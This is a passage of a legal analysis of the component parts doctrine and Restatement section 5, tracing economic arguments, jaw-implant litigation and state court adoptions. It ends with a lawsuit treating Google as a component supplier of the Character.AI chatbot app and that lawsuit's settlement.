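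According to Mansfield, this reasoning does not apply to general-purpose components. A mass-produced valve is cheap, but information about the dangers of all its uses is expensive to collect, so a supplier forced to provide both might have to charge more than anyone would pay. Unlike a consumer, a manufacturer that buys the valve for its log splitters can hire an expert or commission a study, ask only about log splitters, and spread the expense over many sales.

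He thought ordinary negligence law would not solve the problem, although in principle it weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it prevents. In practice, he argued, courts first ask whether the company should have known of the danger, and then whether a warning would have been worth its cost. They therefore leave out the expense of discovering the danger, and printing a warning seems to cost almost nothing.

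The dissent in *Zaza* illustrates his complaint. Gerardo Zaza was burned over a fifth of his body when a tank in a coffee decaffeinating system overflowed with superheated water and carbon. His employer, Maxwell House, had deliberately left out three safety devices. Four of the seven justices held that International, the small family company that built the tank for $7,400, had no duty to put a warning on it. Justice Coleman and two colleagues dissented, reasoning that the additional cost of a warning is usually "rather minimal".

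But International could easily have learned of the danger too. As Coleman pointed out, the plans that called for the holes also disclosed that the tank would hold a mixture heated to 1,700 degrees Fahrenheit. So information costs explain that result poorly. Garibaldi gave a better reason, that a warning from International would have been pointless because the owner, the engineers, the installer and the training company all knew about the danger already. A warning might still have helped Zaza himself.

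Mansfield gave no figures for what it would cost a valve or chain supplier to track its customers' uses. His argument is stronger for commodities with hundreds of uses than for components with a few well-known ones. He acknowledged a similar distinction when he explained why courts give less protection to suppliers that build parts to a customer's specifications, and hold them liable if the specifications are obviously dangerous. He said those suppliers know how the customer will use the part and can charge for their advice.

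### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1982 Richard Cunningham, then a law student at the University of Chicago, proposed that courts place liability on the "cheapest cost avoider", the company that can discover and correct a danger at the lowest cost. Fischer considered this the most powerful economic idea in the field. It is easy to apply when one company is best at both discovering and correcting the danger, as a car's designer is for dangers in the car's design.

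Often the company that can find the danger most cheaply is not the one that can fix it most cheaply. Cunningham called these "joint-care" cases. In Fischer's example, *Beauchamp*, the air valve's manufacturer was better placed to find the danger, and the machine's builder was better placed to deal with it. Cunningham showed that the natural solution, giving each company a duty to do its own part, can waste money.

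Suppose a supplier can detect a danger and warn the builder for $23, and the builder can then remove the danger for $25. Preventing an accident takes both steps and costs $48. Each company compares its own cost with its expected liability, which is the damages it would owe multiplied by the chance of the accident.

| Expected liability | Supplier's choice | Builder's choice | Total cost | Cost if neither acts |
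|---|---|---|---|---|
| $35 | Spends $23 | Spends $25 | $48 | $35 |
| $24 | Spends $23 | Spends nothing and pays $24 in damages | $47 | $24 |

If the expected liability is $35, both companies take care, because the supplier's $23 and the builder's $25 are each less than that. Together they spend $48 to prevent a loss of $35, which wastes $13. If the expected liability is $24, the supplier still finds the danger and warns the builder. But the builder would rather pay $24 in damages than $25 for the repair, so the accident happens anyway and the supplier's $23 is wasted. At these costs, the duties waste money whenever the expected liability is between $23 and $48.

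The problem is that each company faces the whole liability but only part of the cost of prevention. Cunningham proposed dividing the liability in the same proportion as the costs, with the supplier bearing 23/48 and the builder 25/48. With an expected liability of $35, their shares would be about $16.80 and $18.20, so neither would spend anything on prevention, which is the cheaper outcome. With $60, the shares would be $28.75 and $31.25, and both would take care, as they should. A court would need to know each company's costs to apply the formula, and Cunningham thought it impractical.

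Mansfield doubted that even the simple version would work. A supplier would have to estimate before any accident whether it or its customer could deal with the danger more cheaply, and it could hardly make that estimate without studying the danger. Cunningham had answered that a crude estimate would be enough. Mansfield expected most suppliers to protect themselves by telling their customers everything, which would bring back the information costs he wanted to avoid.

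Cunningham's numbers can also support section 5, although comment a does not use them. If the builder alone is liable, it has to weigh the full cost of prevention against the full loss. The builder may be worse than the supplier at detecting the danger, but if detection would cost it $30, it can offer the supplier between $23 and $30 for the information, and both companies gain. This works only if the builder knows there is something to ask about, and the builder in *Beauchamp* may not have known.

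### The shortage of implant materials

Supporters of the rule could point out that suppliers had withdrawn from the implant market. DuPont told Vitek in November 1989 that it would stop filling Vitek's orders for Teflon because it was concerned about lawsuits over the disintegrating jaw implants. Manufacturers also used Teflon in artificial heart valves and blood vessel grafts, so patients with no connection to jaw implants could also be harmed if suppliers withdrew.

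In 1998 the U.S. Congress considered a bill to protect these suppliers. According to the bill's findings, other sources for the threatened materials were unlikely to emerge, the American market was too small to support the investment that new suppliers would need, and trying to develop new suppliers would make devices more expensive.

This is good evidence that litigation can drive suppliers away from a small market, but weaker evidence for section 5. According to another finding in the same bill, courts had generally held that suppliers had no duty to evaluate a device's safety or warn consumers about it. The suppliers left even though they were winning in court, because legal costs outweighed their tiny sales under case law at least as favorable as the new rule. A clear rule may help by ending lawsuits sooner, but a dispute about whether a supplier "substantially" participated can still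 require years of gathering evidence. Implants are also an extreme case, with very small revenues and very serious injuries, so the shortage is weak evidence about suppliers of valves or conveyor parts.

### Suppliers that know about the danger

Mark Hager, the law professor who criticized the jaw-implant rulings, thought the courts had completely misunderstood warnings. They had found no duty to warn because the material was not inherently unsafe. Hager believed that a hidden danger makes a product unsafe, and that a supplier's exposure to liability should grow with its knowledge. Coleman quoted him in *Zaza* when rejecting the ALI's draft.

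Mansfield replied that Hager had relied on an old, unpublished decision, and that later courts had discredited its account of the facts. He also understood Hager to demand that DuPont establish an implant was "provably safe" before selling material for it, which would virtually end such sales. That is a fair objection to a duty to do research, but it does not apply to a narrower duty to act on what the supplier already knows.

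Judge Heaney argued for the narrower duty in his dissent from Bowman's decision. A chemist who had worked at DuPont for over thirty years had testified that Teflon was known to fragment severely under constant pressure from sharp edges. DuPont also knew of studies in which Teflon implants in load-bearing joints had worn badly. Heaney would have let a jury decide whether DuPont should have refused to sell Teflon for implants, or at least given Vitek adequate warnings. His rule would apply only if the supplier knew of the intended use and knew it was dangerous "no matter what the design".

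Bowman's reply was mainly about foreseeable risks. He quoted a Hawaii ruling that repeated the point about hiring experts and added that suppliers would have to second-guess customers whenever an employee received any information about a problem. The point about experts does not answer Heaney's argument, which concerned only actual knowledge. The point about employees is stronger, because it can be hard to say what a large company knows. Mansfield made the same objection to a duty to pass on existing knowledge, arguing that after an accident somebody can usually find a memorandum that an employee read and did not forward.

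DuPont was also a poor test of Heaney's rule. In 1967 it wrote to the Houston hospital where Vitek's founder, Charles Homsy, was developing the implant material. It cited the unfavorable studies and explained that it had not tested Teflon for medical use. Homsy called its account of the research "crucially incomplete" and argued that later work had solved the problems. DuPont sent Vitek a similar statement in 1977, and in 1983 the Food and Drug Administration authorized sales of the implant. If telling the buyer is enough, DuPont had a strong defense without any special rule for components. The trial court accepted that defense as an alternative ground. A supplier that knew about the danger and told nobody, like the one in *Crossfield*, is a harder case for the rule.

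The usual reply in those cases is the argument from *Childress* that a duty would reward ignorance. Bowbeer quoted William Westerbeke, a law professor, who predicted that suppliers might stop sharing routine information or refuse to sell to certain manufacturers. A court could remove the reward by also holding suppliers liable for what they should have known, but suppliers would then have to pay for the research that comment a is meant to spare them. The argument is less convincing when a supplier has its own reasons to learn about the danger. The seller of the chain in *Crossfield*, for instance, also built its own machines and was unlikely to stop doing so to avoid a duty to warn.

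### When nobody else can pay

Comment a's reasoning depends on another company being "already charged with responsibility" for the product. After Vitek went bankrupt, its responsibility was of little help to the jaw-implant patients. In *Zaza*, Garibaldi quoted a federal judge who had answered this kind of objection by saying that higher costs and "stifled innovation" outweigh the benefit of giving plaintiffs "an additional pocket to look to for recovery". Bowman thought it unfair to make suppliers pay for the finished product manufacturer's mistakes.

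These are reasons not to treat the supplier as an insurer, but following them leaves the victim with the loss. They also don't account for the fact that a manufacturer with few assets has less to lose from a lawsuit, and so has less reason to make its product safe. Making suppliers liable would encourage them to check their customers' finances and insurance, which is much cheaper than studying the customers' designs. It would also give suppliers a reason to turn away small and new companies, including those with good products.

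Suppliers have an incentive to keep their distance from customers under section 5 too, because a supplier that helps a customer choose the right component risks liability under ground (b). A customer with little expertise may need that help.

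## How courts have adopted, limited and extended the rule

A court can adopt section 5 itself as the law of its state, but lawyers sometimes say that a state "follows" the section when its courts have done something else. The courts may have applied the component parts doctrine, the older judge-made rule that protects the supplier of a sound component if the supplier did not help design the finished product. Or they may have taken a position on the 1998 Restatement as a whole, usually because of its general test for design defects. A state can reject that test and still protect component suppliers.

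### The list in *Davis v. Komatsu*

In *Davis v. Komatsu* (2001), the Tennessee Supreme Court wrote that "every court presented with the issue has adopted the component parts doctrine" and cited 29 decisions from outside Tennessee, including *Childress*, *Crossfield* and several jaw-implant rulings. Readers can easily mistake this list for a count of the states that have adopted section 5.

Those decisions date from 1977 to 1998, and 28 of the 29 came out before the year the ALI published section 5. A few, such as *Zaza* and a 1997 breast-implant ruling, cited drafts of it. State supreme courts decided only four of the 29, in Delaware, New Jersey, South Dakota and Wyoming, while federal courts decided twelve and intermediate state courts thirteen. The list leaves out *Buonanno*, although Rhode Island's highest court had applied section 5 itself in that case two years earlier.

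The list is better evidence that section 5 matched existing law. Bowbeer wrote that the section stated "what was overwhelmingly the law" long before Henderson and Twerski drafted it. The section's influence is therefore hard to measure, because a court that cites it and rules for a supplier might well have reached the same result without it.

### Tennessee, Texas and New Jersey

In *Davis*, the court clearly adopted the rule. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses at a Sharp microwave oven plant in Memphis. Komatsu made the presses, and another company, Orii, drew up the line's layout to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line when anything broke it. But the layout placed a robot in the last press's beam, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off.

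In September 1996, Davis reached between the posts of the disabled curtain to remove a scrap of metal. A technician restarted the line from the master control panel, and the press crushed Davis's hand. He lost three fingers and half of his thumb. His expert criticized the press line but not the Komatsu press as a separate machine.

A federal judge ruled for Komatsu without a trial. On appeal, the Sixth Circuit asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether Tennessee had a component parts doctrine and, if so, what its limits were. This was a certified question, a federal court's request for a ruling on unsettled state law. The Tennessee Supreme Court answered that the state had the doctrine and that section 5 stated it accurately. The court expressly adopted ground (b) and comment e. A 1978 state statute already covered ground (a) by making manufacturers liable for defective components.

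The court also tried, less convincingly, to derive ground (b) from that statute. Under the statute, a manufacturer is not liable if an "unforeseeable" change makes its safe product dangerous. The court inferred that a supplier should be liable if it substantially participates in the integration, since it can then foresee the change. But excusing suppliers for unforeseeable changes does not make them liable for foreseeable ones. If it did, suppliers that foresaw a danger without taking any part in the design would also be liable, and the court plainly did not want that. The out-of-state cases better support the adoption.

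The court in *Davis* did not decide whether Komatsu should win, or whether Komatsu, whose technician had installed the presses, had substantially participated in designing the line. Both sides had argued about the facts, but the court said those arguments went beyond the certified question.

It is less certain that the Texas Supreme Court adopted the rule in *Bostrom Seating, Inc. v. Crane Carrier Co.* (2004). Dagoberto Gonzales fractured his spine when his garbage truck rolled over. He sued the truck's manufacturer, Crane, which demanded indemnity (full reimbursement) from Bostrom, the maker of the driver's seat. Gonzales's expert criticized the seat for lacking a headrest and for failing to keep its height in a crash, but he testified that it was not defective by itself and could work well in another vehicle. Even Crane's lawyer told the jury that "there isn't anything wrong with the seat".

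The court ruled for Bostrom because Crane had designed the truck and chosen the seat. It thus applied the component parts doctrine to a dispute between two companies, although the plaintiff is usually the injured person. That extension makes sense because a supplier that owes the victim nothing should not have to pay the same damages through the manufacturer.

In *Bostrom*, the court cited section 5 only as support and never said that Texas adopts it. The court's own version of the rule refers to whether the supplier participated in the integration, but omits the word "substantially". The difference did not matter in that case because the supplier had played no part in the truck's design, but it could matter to a supplier that gave a little advice.

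Later courts have described the decision in different ways. In *Toshiba International Corporation v. Shannon Henry and Teresa Henry*, a Texas appeals court wrote that the state's supreme court had "cited favorably" to the Restatement. In a case about deaths involving a generator, a trial judge ruled for the engine's manufacturer under section 5, and the Fifth Circuit said the ruling relied on a doctrine "adopted by the Texas Supreme Court".

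New Jersey's *Zaza* is even harder to count as an adoption, although *The Buck Stops Here* calls it one of the first cases to apply section 5. The court quoted the section while it was still a draft, and based its decision on New Jersey's products liability statute and the state's own precedents. Those precedents had reduced *Verge*'s three factors to the single question of whether the supplier could feasibly have installed the safety device. The sheet-metal company could not have done so, because the shut-off valve belonged in a chute outside the tank and nobody could install the overflow line until the tank was in the plant.

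The majority also reasoned that the installation had substantially changed the tank, an idea from section 402A that section 5 does not use. It added a condition that is not in section 5's black letter, under which a company that builds a component to the buyer's specifications can lose its protection if the specifications are obviously dangerous.

### California's version

In *Ramos* (2016), the California Supreme Court wrote that section 5 "accurately" reflects the component parts doctrine in earlier California cases. It described the doctrine as applying when three conditions hold:

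- The component is not itself defective.
- Manufacturing changes or transforms it into a different finished product.
- A defect in the finished product allegedly injures an end user.

The second condition does not appear in section 5, and it brings back the old problem with "substantial change". Read literally, it would deny protection to the suppliers of the unaltered parts in *Childress* and *Bostrom*. The court probably did not intend this, since it was writing about foundry materials and relied on earlier cases about manufactured parts. The state's standard jury instruction avoids the problem by having jurors decide only whether the component was "integrated".

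The main holding of *Ramos* is that the doctrine does not protect suppliers whose materials directly injure a worker using them as intended. Some had sold metal for the foundry to melt, and others had sold plaster, sand, limestone or marble for the molds. The trial judge dismissed the case because of *Maxton v. Western States Metals*, a 2012 appeals ruling that had protected suppliers on very similar facts.

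The supreme court disapproved *Maxton* on this point. It found that the reasons in comment a did not apply, and noted that these suppliers did not have to guess how their materials would be used. According to the complaint, they intended the foundry to use the materials as it did, and several had designed products specifically for the foundry.

Ramos still had to prove that the materials had a design defect or lacked adequate warnings, and the suppliers could argue that they had reasonably relied on the foundry to warn its workers. A month earlier, in *Webb*, the California Supreme Court had ruled against an asbestos supplier even though its material did end up in a finished product. Together, the cases limit the doctrine to dangers caused by how someone else used a sound component.

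The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025), a standard jury instruction first issued in 2018, requires the plaintiff to prove either a defective component or substantial participation, even though, according to its notes, California courts call the rule a defense. Bowbeer's reading of section 5 would also put the burden of proof on the plaintiff.

The instruction also shows that a state can accept section 5 without the rest of the Restatement. The Restatement requires a plaintiff claiming a design defect to prove that there was a reasonable alternative design. California instead lets the plaintiff show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its risks outweighed its benefits. A supplier that substantially participated in a product's design could therefore be liable in California even if the product would not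 be defective under the Restatement.

According to the notes to the instruction, the California Supreme Court has not decided whether the defense covers only fungible products (interchangeable goods such as sand or standard bolts). If the defense is limited to those products, the supplier of a custom-made part such as a valve could not rely on it.

### How many states have adopted it?

The number depends on what counts as an adoption, even among the leading decisions of state supreme courts:

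| State | Decision | Treatment of section 5 |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | *Zaza* (1996) | Quoted a draft; decided the case under state law |
| Rhode Island | *Buonanno* (1999) | Applied both grounds |
| Tennessee | *Davis* (2001) | Expressly adopted ground (b) and comment e |
| Texas | *Bostrom* (2004) | Cited the section in support of a similar rule |
| California | *Ramos* (2016) | Called it an accurate reflection of state doctrine |

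Rhode Island and Tennessee have adopted Section 5 even under a strict definition of adoption. California also counts if a court can adopt a rule by saying that it already matches state law. Texas and New Jersey count only under looser definitions. Including lower courts' decisions or federal judges' predictions about state law would raise the count but make it a less reliable guide to what each state has settled.

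In *The Products Liability Restatement in the Courts* (2000), the Reporters, Henderson and Twerski, called the section "enormously influential", pointed to a "host" of favorable citations, and predicted that it would probably "put to rest this vexatious issue". The Texas Supreme Court quoted this passage four years later when it ruled for Bostrom. However, the Reporters were assessing their own work after only two years, and favorable citations are a weak measure of influence for a rule that mostly restated existing law.

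Twerski (2025), in *A Quarter Century After the Products Liability Restatement*, found "overwhelming approval of the project". He was also judging his own work, and his verdict covers the whole Restatement, including much more controversial rules on design defects and drugs. McConnell (2025), a lawyer who defends drug and medical device companies, recommended the article, but his summary covered section 5 in one sentence, crediting it with "some clarity". Section 5 may have caused little controversy because it succeeded or because it changed little.

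### Pennsylvania, Florida and Minnesota

McConnell, who practices in Pennsylvania, noted that the Restatement has won less acceptance there than most people expected. The state's supreme court declined to adopt it in *Tincher v. Omega Flex* (2014), a case about a house fire that began after lightning punctured a flexible steel gas pipe. The court kept section 402A of the Second Restatement and allowed plaintiffs to prove a design defect either through consumers' expectations or by weighing the product's risks against the cost of precautions.

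*Tincher* concerned the general test for design defects, so it did not necessarily end the protection for component suppliers in Pennsylvania. In *Orion Insurance v. United Technologies* (1980), one of the 29 cases in the *Davis* list, a federal court in the state had ruled for the manufacturer of a helicopter part built to the buyer's specifications, without relying on section 5.

Florida appeals courts have ruled both for and against component suppliers. *The Buck Stops Here* traces the state's component rule to *Shell Oil Co. v. Harrison* (1982). Shell had sold a toxic chemical in bulk to Kerr-McGee, which reformulated it and sold it in one-gallon jugs. A jug broke in a family's garage, exposing them to the vapors. The appeals court held that Shell had no duty to warn the jug's final users. Another appeals court quoted section 5 in *Scheman-Gonzalez v. Saber Manufacturing Co.* (2002) when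 it revived a claim against a component supplier.

The Florida Supreme Court then rejected the Restatement's design test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015). William Aubin had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working around joint compounds that contained Union Carbide's fiber. An appeals court had used the Restatement's test to overturn his verdict. The supreme court instead kept the consumer expectations test, which Florida had followed since 1976. It also left the jury to decide whether Union Carbide had adequately relied on the compounds' manufacturers to warn users, much as California did in *Webb*. But a state can reject the Restatement's definition of a design defect and still use section 5 to decide which companies are liable for one.

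Minnesota's leading case, *Gray v. Badger Mining* (2004), did not settle whether the state would follow section 5 when the danger comes from a finished product, because the component itself had allegedly caused the harm. A foundry worker with silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, sued the company that had supplied the foundry's sand. The Minnesota Supreme Court let his claim about inadequate warnings continue, and the California Supreme Court later cited the decision with approval in *Ramos*. Before *Gray*, federal judges in the jaw-implant litigation had applied the component parts doctrine as Minnesota law, but their prediction of state law does not bind Minnesota's own courts.

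### Equipment that needs another company's dangerous part

Asbestos cases from Navy ships raised the reverse question of whether a manufacturer is liable for parts that others add to its product. Companies sold pumps and turbines without asbestos, and the Navy added asbestos insulation or gaskets from other suppliers. The equipment's manufacturer could argue, like a component supplier, that it had sold a sound product and that someone else had made it dangerous. Lawyers call this the "bare-metal defense".

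The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a complete version of that defense in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a case brought by the families of two Navy veterans who had developed cancer. By six votes to three, it held that a manufacturer has a duty to warn if:

- its product requires the incorporation of a part;
- it knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses; and
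- it has no reason to believe that the users will realize the danger.

The majority also rejected a broader rule that would have required a warning whenever the manufacturer could foresee that somebody would add a dangerous part. That rule would have forced companies to imagine every possible use and combination, an objection similar to the one in comment a. When a part is required, however, the manufacturer already knows that the combination will occur. The majority reasoned that the equipment's manufacturer is often better placed than the part's supplier to warn about the combination. It also gave weight to maritime law's traditional concern for sailors. The dissenters would have left the duty to warn with the companies that made the asbestos products.

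Under *DeVries*, a manufacturer's duty to warn depends partly on its knowledge, whereas comment b leaves open what a supplier must do when it knows about a danger and its buyer does not. But the ruling covers only maritime law, and state courts have disagreed about similar claims. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court had ruled for the manufacturers of valves and pumps used on warships. In *Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc.* (2020), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that manufacturers of products designed to require replacement parts containing asbestos had a duty to warn about the danger, even if other companies made those parts.

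*Whelan* is compatible with *Zaza*, although *Whelan* helps plaintiffs and *Zaza* helps suppliers. The sheet-metal company in *Zaza* followed another company's plans, while a manufacturer whose product cannot run without asbestos parts is responsible for the design that requires them.

### Google as a component supplier

In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied section 5 to a chatbot. Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the app's developer and Google, alleging that Google had contributed the underlying technology and supplied essential computing services. The court applied the section 5 test from *Scheman-Gonzalez* and, accepting her allegations as true as it had to at that stage, refused to dismiss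 the claim against Google as a component manufacturer. It reasoned that Google would not be a supplier just because the app used similar technology that Google had made public, but Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed directly to the app's design. On substantial participation, the court relied on her allegation that the app could not have existed without Google's cloud services and chips. That is a generous reading of ground (b), because a supplier can provide something essential without influencing the design, and under comment e technical services alone are not enough.

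In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this case before trial, along with several similar lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.
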